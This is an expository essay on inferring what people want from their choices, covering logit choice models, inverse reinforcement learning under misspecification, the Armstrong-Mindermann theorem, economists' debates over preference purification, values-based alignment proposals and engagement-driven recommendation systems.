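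In their model, an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its attributes, people choose by the logit formula, and an observer uses Bayes's rule to infer the attributes' utilities from the choice. Suppose someone chooses among three bags, which contain candy X, candy A and candy B, and picks the one with X. Each candy is worth 1 or 2 to her, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so there are eight possible combinations of values. The combination in which all three candies are worth 1 has a prior probability of 0.6³, or 0.216, and gives her choice a probability of 1/3. The product is 0.072. Dividing it by the sum of the products for all eight combinations, which is 1/3, gives a posterior probability of 0.216, the same as the prior. The posterior probabilities of the four combinations in which X is worth 2 add up to 0.556, compared with 0.4 before the choice. The expected value of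 X therefore rises from 1.40 to 1.56.

| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Expected value of X |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

The first choice teaches the observer nothing about X, because both bags contain it.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. For half of the students, the attributes were candies. For the other half, they were electric shocks, and the students judged how well the person tolerated X. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, with no parameters fitted to the answers. The researchers also built a rival model from ten cues, such as the number of attributes in the chosen bag. For candies, the rival performed worse than the first model even with all ten cues fitted to the data.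 For shocks, it performed better with only two cues, and a single cue described 21 of 39 students better than the first model did. Some people probably use simple cues when the options are unpleasant.

Cues can also conflict. Rachel picks X alone over two other single candies, while Lee picks X and A together over two other pairs. Rachel's bag contains fewer candies that could explain her choice, but Lee gave up more candies. A theory that lists cues must also specify their weights to determine which matters more. According to the inverted choice formula, Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of a preference for X, and participants in a second experiment agreed.

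### When the choice model is wrong

A misspecified model has assumptions that exclude the process that produced the data. The observer who was sure that the commuter knew about the toll had such a model. Suppose she actually minds a dollar as much as four minutes and thinks the bridge is free. After ten mornings, this observer gives that trade-off a probability of about one in 50 million. Someone who never watched her drive and stayed at even odds would be much closer to the truth.

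Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same kind of failure when they simulated people with many different biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner can use to value each state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

The value of a state is the reward r from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over possible outcomes. Changing one part of this equation produces a biased planner. Inflating the probability P of good outcomes produces an optimist, lowering the discount factor γ produces a short-sighted person, and giving negative rewards more weight produces a loss-averse person.

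An observer who treated these biased planners as rational apart from random noise could do worse than one who never watched them. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but only roughly the right strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In small artificial worlds with 64 possible reward functions, every bias except the one based on dislike of losses had some strength at which the planner's behaviour revealed more about its reward than rational behaviour did. For example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way in one traffic situation whether she likes high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and otherwise merges and stays in her lane. The gambler's fallacy revealed a taste for oranges in much the same way in the earlier example. But the results from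 the artificial worlds are for the most favourable strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. Chan and colleagues used simulations because they couldn't assign biases to real people or check an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

Checking predictions is a poor way to tell whether the choice model is wrong. Suppose a student spends 99 evenings on dull exercises and passes an exam on the hundredth day. A model in which she enjoys dull exercises predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has her goal right but makes a few errors about how she plans can easily score lower. The difference becomes obvious only if somebody offers her a quicker way to prepare, which the first model predicts she will turn down. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about a smoker who wants to quit, arguing that a model can predict her behavior very well and still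 be wrong about what she values.

### How much error is tolerable?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the standard choice models still allow correct inference with unlimited data. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can infer the wrong reward function if that assumption is even slightly off. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model still infers a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions, as long as people take those actions more often than any others in every state, whatever pattern their remaining errors follow.

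That condition covers people who are careless or in a hurry, but it excludes mistakes that most people make. Under the weights that Abaluck and Gruber estimated for Medicare drug plans, about two thirds of buyers choosing between plans A and B would take B, the more expensive one. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that B is the better choice, and would become more confident of this with more data.

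Sometimes the observer needs to rank every possible course of action correctly, for instance because the best one may become unavailable. In that case, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β. If the observer assumes the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what actions lead to, none of the standard models can guarantee that the observer will identify even the best actions.

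Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

The ambiguity at the river helps to explain this. Suppose the observer thinks the commuter values each step at 99% of the one before, and considers a reward function that adds 990 points when she reaches the river and subtracts 1,000 one step later. At a rate of 99%, the later loss is worth 990 points when she reaches the river, so the two amounts cancel and her behaviour can't rule out this reward function. But if her true rate is 98%, the loss is worth only 980. A machine that adopted this reward function and later planned with the correct rate would count passing the river as worth 10 points, enough to send her the long way round for no reason. If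 the amounts were 99,000 and 100,000, passing the river would count as worth 1,000 points.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny differences in observed behaviour can correspond to very different reward functions. Someone who chooses the ring road 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, but the model assigns them opposite preferences. Confusing the two does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but more if they care a great deal and choose carelessly.

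These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the data, and a particular program may well pick a better one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problems. In the commute, the only features are minutes and dollars, and no weights on them could create a bonus at the river that disappears one step later. Knowing what the person cares about therefore gives real protection, but only if the true reward function is among those the observer allows. Leaving out an attribute restores the risk.

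### Work since 2025

Researchers had long hoped to avoid choosing a bias by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues investigated learning biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved in 2018 that many different pairs of goals and biases can explain the same behaviour. Recent work has mostly made the assumptions about people more realistic.

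Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn the usual problem around. They assume that they know what a driver wants, which is to reach her destination quickly without hitting anything, and infer what she fails to notice. Before setting off, the driver picks a set C of objects to think about, with probability:

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H(s,C)}$$

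V is how well she would really do with a plan that takes account only of those objects, |C| is the number of objects, and H is her bias towards noticing some kinds of object and ignoring others. A driver from southern California, for example, might tend to ignore ice. In the simulation, a driver with a moderate bias of this kind drives over the first patch of ice but not the second, and one with a strong bias drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

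Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips each. They could estimate a bias about traffic cones, which carry only a small penalty when hit, more accurately than a bias about parked cars, which end the trip. Because a crash is so serious, even a driver who is biased against noticing parked cars pays attention to them, so the bias rarely affects what she does. The method also worked in a simulator with traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. These scenes are much more realistic than walks on a grid, but the drivers were again artificial.

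This approach resembles that of the economists who held that a dollar of premium should count as much as a dollar spent at the pharmacy. In both cases, the researchers can identify the error because they decided in advance what the person wants. Assuming that people want to avoid crashes is easy to defend, but assuming what they want for lunch is harder to justify.

Earlier methods, including those that allow for biases, assume that a person's way of behaving is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead considers someone who is still learning what her options are like. The commuter might take the bridge every morning for a month, then switch to local streets when the first toll bill arrives. A model that assumes fixed behaviour has to average the two periods, so it estimates that she minds the toll moderately. A model that allows for learning can treat the first month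 as the behaviour of someone who didn't know the price, and rely mainly on what she did after the bill came.

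## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what is a mistake

If someone tells the buyer of plan B that she has wasted $200, she may answer that she likes low premiums or that she has trusted the company for years. Either answer adds an attribute to the list, and if that attribute gets enough weight, plan B becomes the best plan for her. The same defence works for any choice, even buying the most expensive of four otherwise identical index funds, because the buyer can say that he likes the fund's name.

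If we explain her choice by adding a low premium as an attribute she values for its own sake, she should still want plan B after seeing the total costs. If she switches to plan A, the taste for low premiums looks invented. Better-informed choices can expose a mistake in this way. But someone defending her original choice can reply that she likes low premiums only when nobody shows her the totals, which sounds absurd but is consistent with everything she has done.

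Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. An economist who lists the options as "cake" and "fruit" will call him inconsistent. But if Joe sees cake at the front and cake at the back as different options, he hasn't contradicted himself. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden quote the game theorist Michael Bacharach, who held that decision theory has "no unproblematically given 'same things'". To call Joe inconsistent, someone must first decide that position on the counter doesn't matter, and his choices can't settle that.

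### One buyer, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases, ignorance and carelessness. Her behaviour, π, is a complete list of what she does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if:

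$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. He still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. So without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

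Suppose the buyer chooses between plans A and B in two situations. A short brochure prints only the premiums, and a full brochure prints the total costs as well. She takes plan B after reading the short brochure and plan A after reading the full one. Here are four explanations, all of which predict both choices:

| Explanation | How she plans | What she wants | The plan a helper should buy for her |
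|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | Takes the plan that looks best on the figures in front of her | A low total cost | A |
| Anti-rational | Takes the plan that looks worst on the figures in front of her | A high total cost | B |
| Perfect | Always gets what she wants | Plan B after a short brochure, plan A after a full one | Whichever she would have bought |
| Habitual | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing | Either |

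The anti-rational buyer wants to spend a lot but chooses the plan she thinks costs less. When she sees only the premiums, $600 for plan A and $400 for plan B, she thinks plan A costs more, so she takes plan B. When she sees the total costs, she learns that plan B costs more and takes plan A.

The same trick works for anyone. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R:

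$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The perfect buyer is the extreme case of the attribute-adding defence. The observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. She then never makes a mistake, because the observer has defined what she wants as what she does.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two hypotheses make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. Physicists can use either hypothesis to make predictions, but someone who has to buy insurance for the woman needs to know which explanation in the table is correct, because the explanations support different choices.

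The helper can't play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, so that buying the wrong plan can leave her 2 points worse off than the right one. The helper can limit the expected loss to 1 point by tossing a coin, but if it knows nothing about what she wants, no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

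Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, such as the imaginary bonus for reaching the river in the commuting example. An observer can resolve many of them by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity between mistakes and preferences, because an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward could produce her behaviour in every one of them.

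### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face problems like this and usually solve them by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the anti-rational buyer is not a needlessly complicated invention, although most people first think she is. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

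Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The habitual buyer's program comes very close to that limit, because it is the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. The perfect buyer's program is also close, because it is the behaviour plus an instruction to reward it. The anti-rational buyer's program is the misled buyer's program with two minus signs added, so choosing the simplest explanation can hardly distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposites.

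These results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little space. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would first have to decide which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the habitual and perfect ones, because it has to specify which choices are errors and how large each error is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to say why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in each person. We can observe what someone paid for the chocolate, but not what it was worth to them.

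This last claim is a conjecture rather than a theorem. The best evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people in a single culture disagree about the right answer to well-known decision puzzles, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. If several sensible explanations fit the same behaviour, choosing one of them requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. I find this plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a simplicity rule that can't distinguish a goal from its opposite is already useless for inferring preferences.

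Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems, including those that count the program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the habitual and perfect buyers, but not someone who follows a habit in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the other half.

### What the theorem leaves open

We can still be confident that the buyer is not trying to lose money, but the theorem shows that this confidence must rest on assumptions we cannot get from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

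Behaviour becomes informative again once an observer adds an assumption. Suppose he assumes that people who have read the total costs usually choose what they want. The choice after the full brochure then counts heavily against the hypothesis that the buyer is anti-rational, and the choice after the short brochure shows how people choose without the totals. The study of pharmacists' shopping relied on an assumption of this kind. So did the program that inferred Alice's taste for the Vegetarian Cafe, which allowed for consistent, naive and sophisticated planners but not anti-rational ones. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient, but their theorem doesn't establish how many are needed.

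Evidence about how a person thinks can also help identify their goals. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Calling makes sense under either goal, even though the two are opposites in this hand.

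If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half. She would then seem to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* a half, she would seem to want Bob. Both readings assume that the quantity we identify as her "chance of winning" really is one. We couldn't confirm this from a label, because quantities in the brain have none, and even a programmer can give a variable a misleading name. Using brain scans would therefore require new assumptions, though perhaps ones that are easier to defend.

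We could also ask the buyer what she wanted, but her answer is behaviour too. If she says "I thought the drug bills would be lower", someone who insists she is anti-rational can add that she says the opposite of what she means. Taking her at her word assumes that people mostly report their aims honestly. I think this is very reasonable, but it is still an assumption. A person's account of her aims can also change depending on when she is asked.

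### An agent inside the person

Economists had a parallel argument about correcting people's choices. Infante and colleagues criticise an approach they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Under this approach, an economist who finds inconsistent choices treats some of them as mistakes. She then tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control, and judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences.

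According to Infante and colleagues, this procedure treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists study the shell in detail but have no psychological account of the agent inside. They take for granted that removing the errors would reveal a single consistent set of preferences.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of these figures seems to be a mistake. The students' choices alone don't show which one.

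Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. In the cafeteria he knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He must still decide how much health to give up for how much pleasure, and perhaps neither facts nor logic can settle that. If they can't, he makes no error in reasoning when he takes whichever food is at the front, as Joe does. Removing all of Joe's errors might then leave his choices unchanged.

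This argument is a direct problem for attribute weights. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *‘On the Econ within’*, the weight a person puts on an attribute depends on how much attention she pays to it, and her attention depends on things like how shops display products. A psychologist can explain her choice by explaining where her attention goes, and calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to that explanation.

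Infante and colleagues do accept some mistakes as uncontroversial. Energy companies often sell the same gas or electricity under complicated tariffs, and many households fail to pick the cheapest supplier. They allow that it may be reasonable to treat this as an error, because price ranks the tariffs objectively. The same reasoning applies to the dominated health plans, the identical index funds and most of the case against plan B, since premiums and pharmacy bills are both money, but it doesn't settle how much a buyer should pay for a company that answers the phone.

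Infante and colleagues also accept that a professional may have to make someone's preferences consistent in order to act. For example, a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She might reasonably fit a consistent set of preferences to those answers. An economist does something similar when he assigns a single home address to a person who has two, so that his model of local unemployment will run. Infante and colleagues object only if the doctor claims to have discovered what the patient wanted all along.

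### Using only some of the choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. In their framework, as Infante and colleagues describe it, each choice has a set of objects and a set of ancillary conditions. Ancillary conditions are features of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the economist regards as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of food on a counter. The economist respects a person's preference for one object over another if it holds under all ancillary conditions, and draws no conclusion if it changes with them.

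Suppose one student had both median valuations of the mug. She would choose the mug over $2 whether or not she already owned it, so she prefers the mug to $2. She would always take $10 over the mug. Between $3.12 and $7.12, her choice depends on ownership, and Bernheim and Rangel, using only her choices, would leave open which she prefers.

This result is also little help to someone deciding whether to give her the mug or $5. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the economist discard "suspect" choices, made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her plans. This works well for the drug plan buyer. The short brochure left out information she needed, so the economist discards her choice of plan B and keeps her choice of plan A.

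The mug is harder. One economist might discard the owners' answers because people exaggerate losses, and so value the mug at $3.12. Another might get $7.12 by discarding the other answers, because someone who has never owned the mug can't imagine having it. Hunger in the cafeteria raises the same question, since it may distort Joe's judgement of the cake or may help him predict how good it will taste. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a theory of preferences can't itself determine which conditions are ancillary, so economists have to bring in outside judgements about what is good for people.

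That objection is correct, but I don't think it defeats the method. An economist using Bernheim and Rangel's method has to name the choices she discards, so a critic can put them back and see what changes. An economist who estimates a hidden utility function can make the same judgement in an equation, where few readers will notice it.

### Modest assumptions about beliefs

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin keep all the choices and add assumptions that almost everyone accepts. They assume that a person prefers more money to less whatever happens, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Under these assumptions, her bets reveal her beliefs, which an economist can compare with the facts.

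Recall the person who saw three heads in a row and then turned down $120 on heads and $90 on tails for $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If q is the probability she gives to tails, and she simply wants the higher expected payment, her choice implies:

$$85(1-q) + 120q > 120(1-q) + 90q$$

This simplifies to 65q > 35, so she bets as though the probability of tails were more than about 54%. The coin is fair, so the true probability is 50%. The economist has found a mistake without knowing anything else about what she likes.

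A person's bet on tails after a run of heads can always be explained by saying that she enjoys winning that way, in which case her belief about the coin may be accurate. Infante and colleagues raise a different doubt about inferring false beliefs from choices, directed at economists who use a similar method to correct patients' answers about risk. People often choose as though a 1% chance were larger than it is. But if an experimenter has just told them that the chance is 1% and then asks them what it is, they will say 1%, so their choices don't show that they hold a false belief.

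This is a good objection to inferring beliefs from bets alone, and it suggests checking them by asking the bettor what she believes. If the person who bets on tails says that tails is due, Kőszegi and Rabin's explanation looks right. If she says the chance is exactly a half but makes the same bet, a liking for tails or an odd rule of thumb becomes more plausible. The check assumes she is honest, but it requires few assumptions about what she wants.

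### Joe at the mirror

Hausman defends a more cautious kind of inference. He defines a preference as a comparison that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. A preference can rest on false beliefs or distorted thinking, so satisfying it may not make the person better off. He therefore treats preferences only as evidence about well-being. An economist who uses them this way needs to notice when the evidence is unreliable, but doesn't have to uncover a complete hidden ranking.

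Hausman applies this to Joe. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concludes that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that Joe would really prefer the fruit. He infers this from ordinary facts about Joe, without mentioning an agent inside him.

Infante and colleagues reply by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can stick too rigidly to his resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria hungry and found that he had brought only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted that too. An economist who treats Joe's judgement at the mirror as his true preference needs a reason to trust it over his judgement at the counter. Asking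 Joe which judgement he identifies with won't help, because his answer may also depend on whether he is at the mirror or the counter.

Hausman also suggests testing preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that such experiments exist. When experimenters ask people to choose between two options and to price each one separately, some people choose one but put a higher price on the other. Neither method is obviously biased, so the experimenters can't tell which answer reflects the true preference.

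*The Econ within or the Econ above* supports Hausman's side by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality means reasoning correctly, so a theory that relies on it needs something in the person that does the reasoning. Structural rationality only requires a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions to fit together. On the structural account, Joe's corrected preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent, whether or not any process in his head could produce them.

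This does remove the inner agent, but coherence alone rarely picks out one set of preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage discovered as much about himself. He considered two choices:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

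Savage, like many people, preferred the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. His own theory of rational choice allowed him to prefer the safer gamble in both or the riskier one in both, but not a mix. So he imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that, in each choice, the two gambles differed only on tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, both choices came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

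Someone else who made the same discovery could reverse the first preference instead and be just as coherent as Savage. A third person might decide that the theory was wrong. To be coherent, Savage had to give something up, but he decided what by consulting his own taste.

I think Hausman is right about many real cases. If Joe plans to eat fruit, tells his friends so, chooses it on most days and regrets the cake every time, these facts together are strong evidence that he prefers fruit, even though none is decisive alone. If he is evenly divided, Infante and colleagues are right that there may be no fact about which he prefers.

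### Preferences that rest on reasons

Both sides assume that somebody can say which attributes matter to Joe. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offered a theory in 2013 of where that list comes from. They propose that people prefer one option to another because of its properties, and that at any moment only some properties motivate a person. Let M be the set of properties that motivate her, and let P(x) be the properties in M that option x has. Then:

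$$x \succsim_M y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(x) \ge P(y)$$

The symbol on the left means that she likes x at least as much as y while M motivates her. The one on the right ranks combinations of properties, and this ranking stays fixed when M changes. The model resembles Lancaster's, except that each property is either present or absent, and a person can disregard some of them.

Suppose Joe ranks creamy food above healthy food, and healthy food above food with neither property. In the cafeteria, both properties motivate him, so he chooses the creamy cake over the healthy fruit. At the mirror, only health motivates him, so he prefers the fruit, even though his underlying ranking hasn't changed.

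Dietrich and List proved that, under a technical condition on which sets of properties can motivate someone, preferences have this form exactly when they meet two requirements. The person must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property starts to motivate her, it must not change her ranking of two options that both lack it. A researcher who knows what motivates Joe in each setting could find that he violates these requirements.

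The theory represents a list of attributes that we already have, but it doesn't determine which attributes belong on the list. A researcher who sees only Joe's choices in the cafeteria can explain them equally well by supposing that he is motivated only by whether an item is at the front. She can't use the equation to establish that creaminess is the real reason.

It does make the attribute-adding defence harder to use, because each new attribute becomes a claim about Joe's reasons, which researchers can investigate by asking him why he took the cake, or by hiding the counter and giving him a printed menu. Few people would say they bought a cake because it was at the front. Even so, a property that motivates Joe may not be a good reason for eating cake, and the theory doesn't settle whether the properties that motivate him in the cafeteria or at the mirror should guide someone acting on his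 behalf.

### Learning values instead of preferences

Some AI researchers conclude that machines should learn the values or reasons behind people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them from reasons and values, often while making a decision. They want machines to learn the concepts people use to evaluate options, and to model how people trade one value against another or decline to. They would also have an AI assistant follow standards for good assistants agreed by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy one user's preferences as fully as possible. A good human adviser who noticed the $200 would probably mention it and ask whether she had a reason for choosing plan B, and an assistant could do the same without first inferring her reward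 function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem seriously. They warn that a machine given a list of known biases may lack an important one, and that a machine built to learn the biases needs some limit on the possible errors. They suggest assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. This would exclude the anti-rational buyer, who puts effort into getting what she doesn't want, but it is still a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that explains biases as good adaptations to the environments in which humans evolved, and objected that it would treat what evolution selected for as people's goals.

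Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They propose "thick" models of value, which would restrict what can count as a value so that a machine could tell, for example, a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling. They describe this work as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

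Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, gives examples of questions such a model might use. He identifies values with certain policies about what to pay attention to. For example, someone who values honesty with her friends looks for chances to be open with them. An interviewer can check that she has such a policy by asking what chances she has noticed recently and when she thinks openness would be out of place. The interviewer can then check that it is a value, and not just a means to something else, by asking whether she would be glad to have a clone do it for her. Most people would let a clone watch the road for them if they could be sure of arriving safely, but far fewer would send one to confide in their friends.

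In Edelman's main example, Janet takes a job at a company called Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says she believes in taking responsibility for her family, so the job might seem to express her values. An interviewer asks what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have thought of many different ones. If she considered only jobs that would feed her children, the choice reveals more about her situation than about her values, and Edelman would not count it as evidence that she wants the job.

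This is more informative than a record that Janet took the job. It would also help with the buyer of plan B, because an interviewer could ask whether she had looked at drug payments at all. But Edelman admits that answering his questions takes more introspection and articulacy than making a choice, and that the answers are much harder to verify. His draft leaves a space for a real interview transcript but doesn't include one.

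The objections to preferences also apply to values. Joe may report different values at the mirror and at the counter. An interviewer who decides that a clone test separates values from means has made a normative assumption, and interview answers are still behaviour. So the case for values has to rest on evidence that they work better in practice. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people when hungry and when full, or before and after a stressful day, to see whether their values change less than their choices do. They could also have different interviewers question the same person and compare the results.

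Above all, they could find cases in which a machine that has learned someone's values and a machine that has learned her preferences recommend different things. They could then randomly assign people to one recommendation or the other and ask them weeks later, in more than one setting, whether they are glad of the result. It isn't obvious that the recommendations based on values would do better. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people's past choices guided AI agents better on average than their written instructions did. A skilled interviewer might draw out more than people write on their own, but that would have to be shown.

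## Recommendation systems that learn from clicks and purchases

A recommendation system is software that picks which posts, videos or products to show a person. Asking her what she wants every time is impractical, so the system relies mostly on records of what she did before. It predicts what she will click, watch or buy next and puts the most likely items at the top. Even very accurate predictions can be a poor guide to what she wants.

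In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. She never runs out of milk, and she discovers new foods she enjoys. But she can't resist Doritos when they are in front of her, so she used to buy only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders more and larger bags, and she eats far more of them than she would like. The manufacturer doesn't profit from this, since it sells pantries, not snacks, and wants her to like hers enough to recommend it to her friends.

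More data would improve the pantry's forecasts of how much she will eat, but wouldn't show whether she is glad to have eaten it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that has to be inferred backwards from behavioural data. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return and uses the known speed of sound in water to calculate a distance. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a choice model.

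They propose two kinds of evidence besides clicks. One is behaviour that takes more thought, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. If people click a lot but rarely do anything more deliberate, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. The other is a small survey that asks people what they want on reflection. If it showed that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the maker could apply the finding to similar customers who didn't take the survey.

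### A user with two selves

Three of the same researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had already modeled the problem formally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform tries to make its users happy but observes only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue by comparing the value of staying with the value of doing something else, allowing for the risk that the impulsive self will keep her there too long. The reflective self also decides whether she opens the app at all. The researchers treat only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own, which anyone who sided with Joe at the cafeteria counter could dispute.

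Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while she still wants more.
- W is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, which the researchers call its moreishness.

She first consumes an average of 1/(1−q) items that she values, and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. The expected number of items, T, and her expected utility, S, are therefore:

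$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose a video is worth 2 to her and the time it takes is worth 1. The platform then changes what it shows her:

| Videos on offer | v | q | p | Videos watched | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
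| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Three of the changes raise her viewing from five videos to eight. One makes her better off and two make her worse off, but the platform records the same session length each time. The padded videos harm her even though she isn't watching on impulse, because she has to watch a long series to learn what one short video could have covered.

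If the platform makes its videos steadily more moreish, her viewing climbs to ten videos and then drops suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. This may explain why some of the heaviest social media users suddenly delete their accounts.

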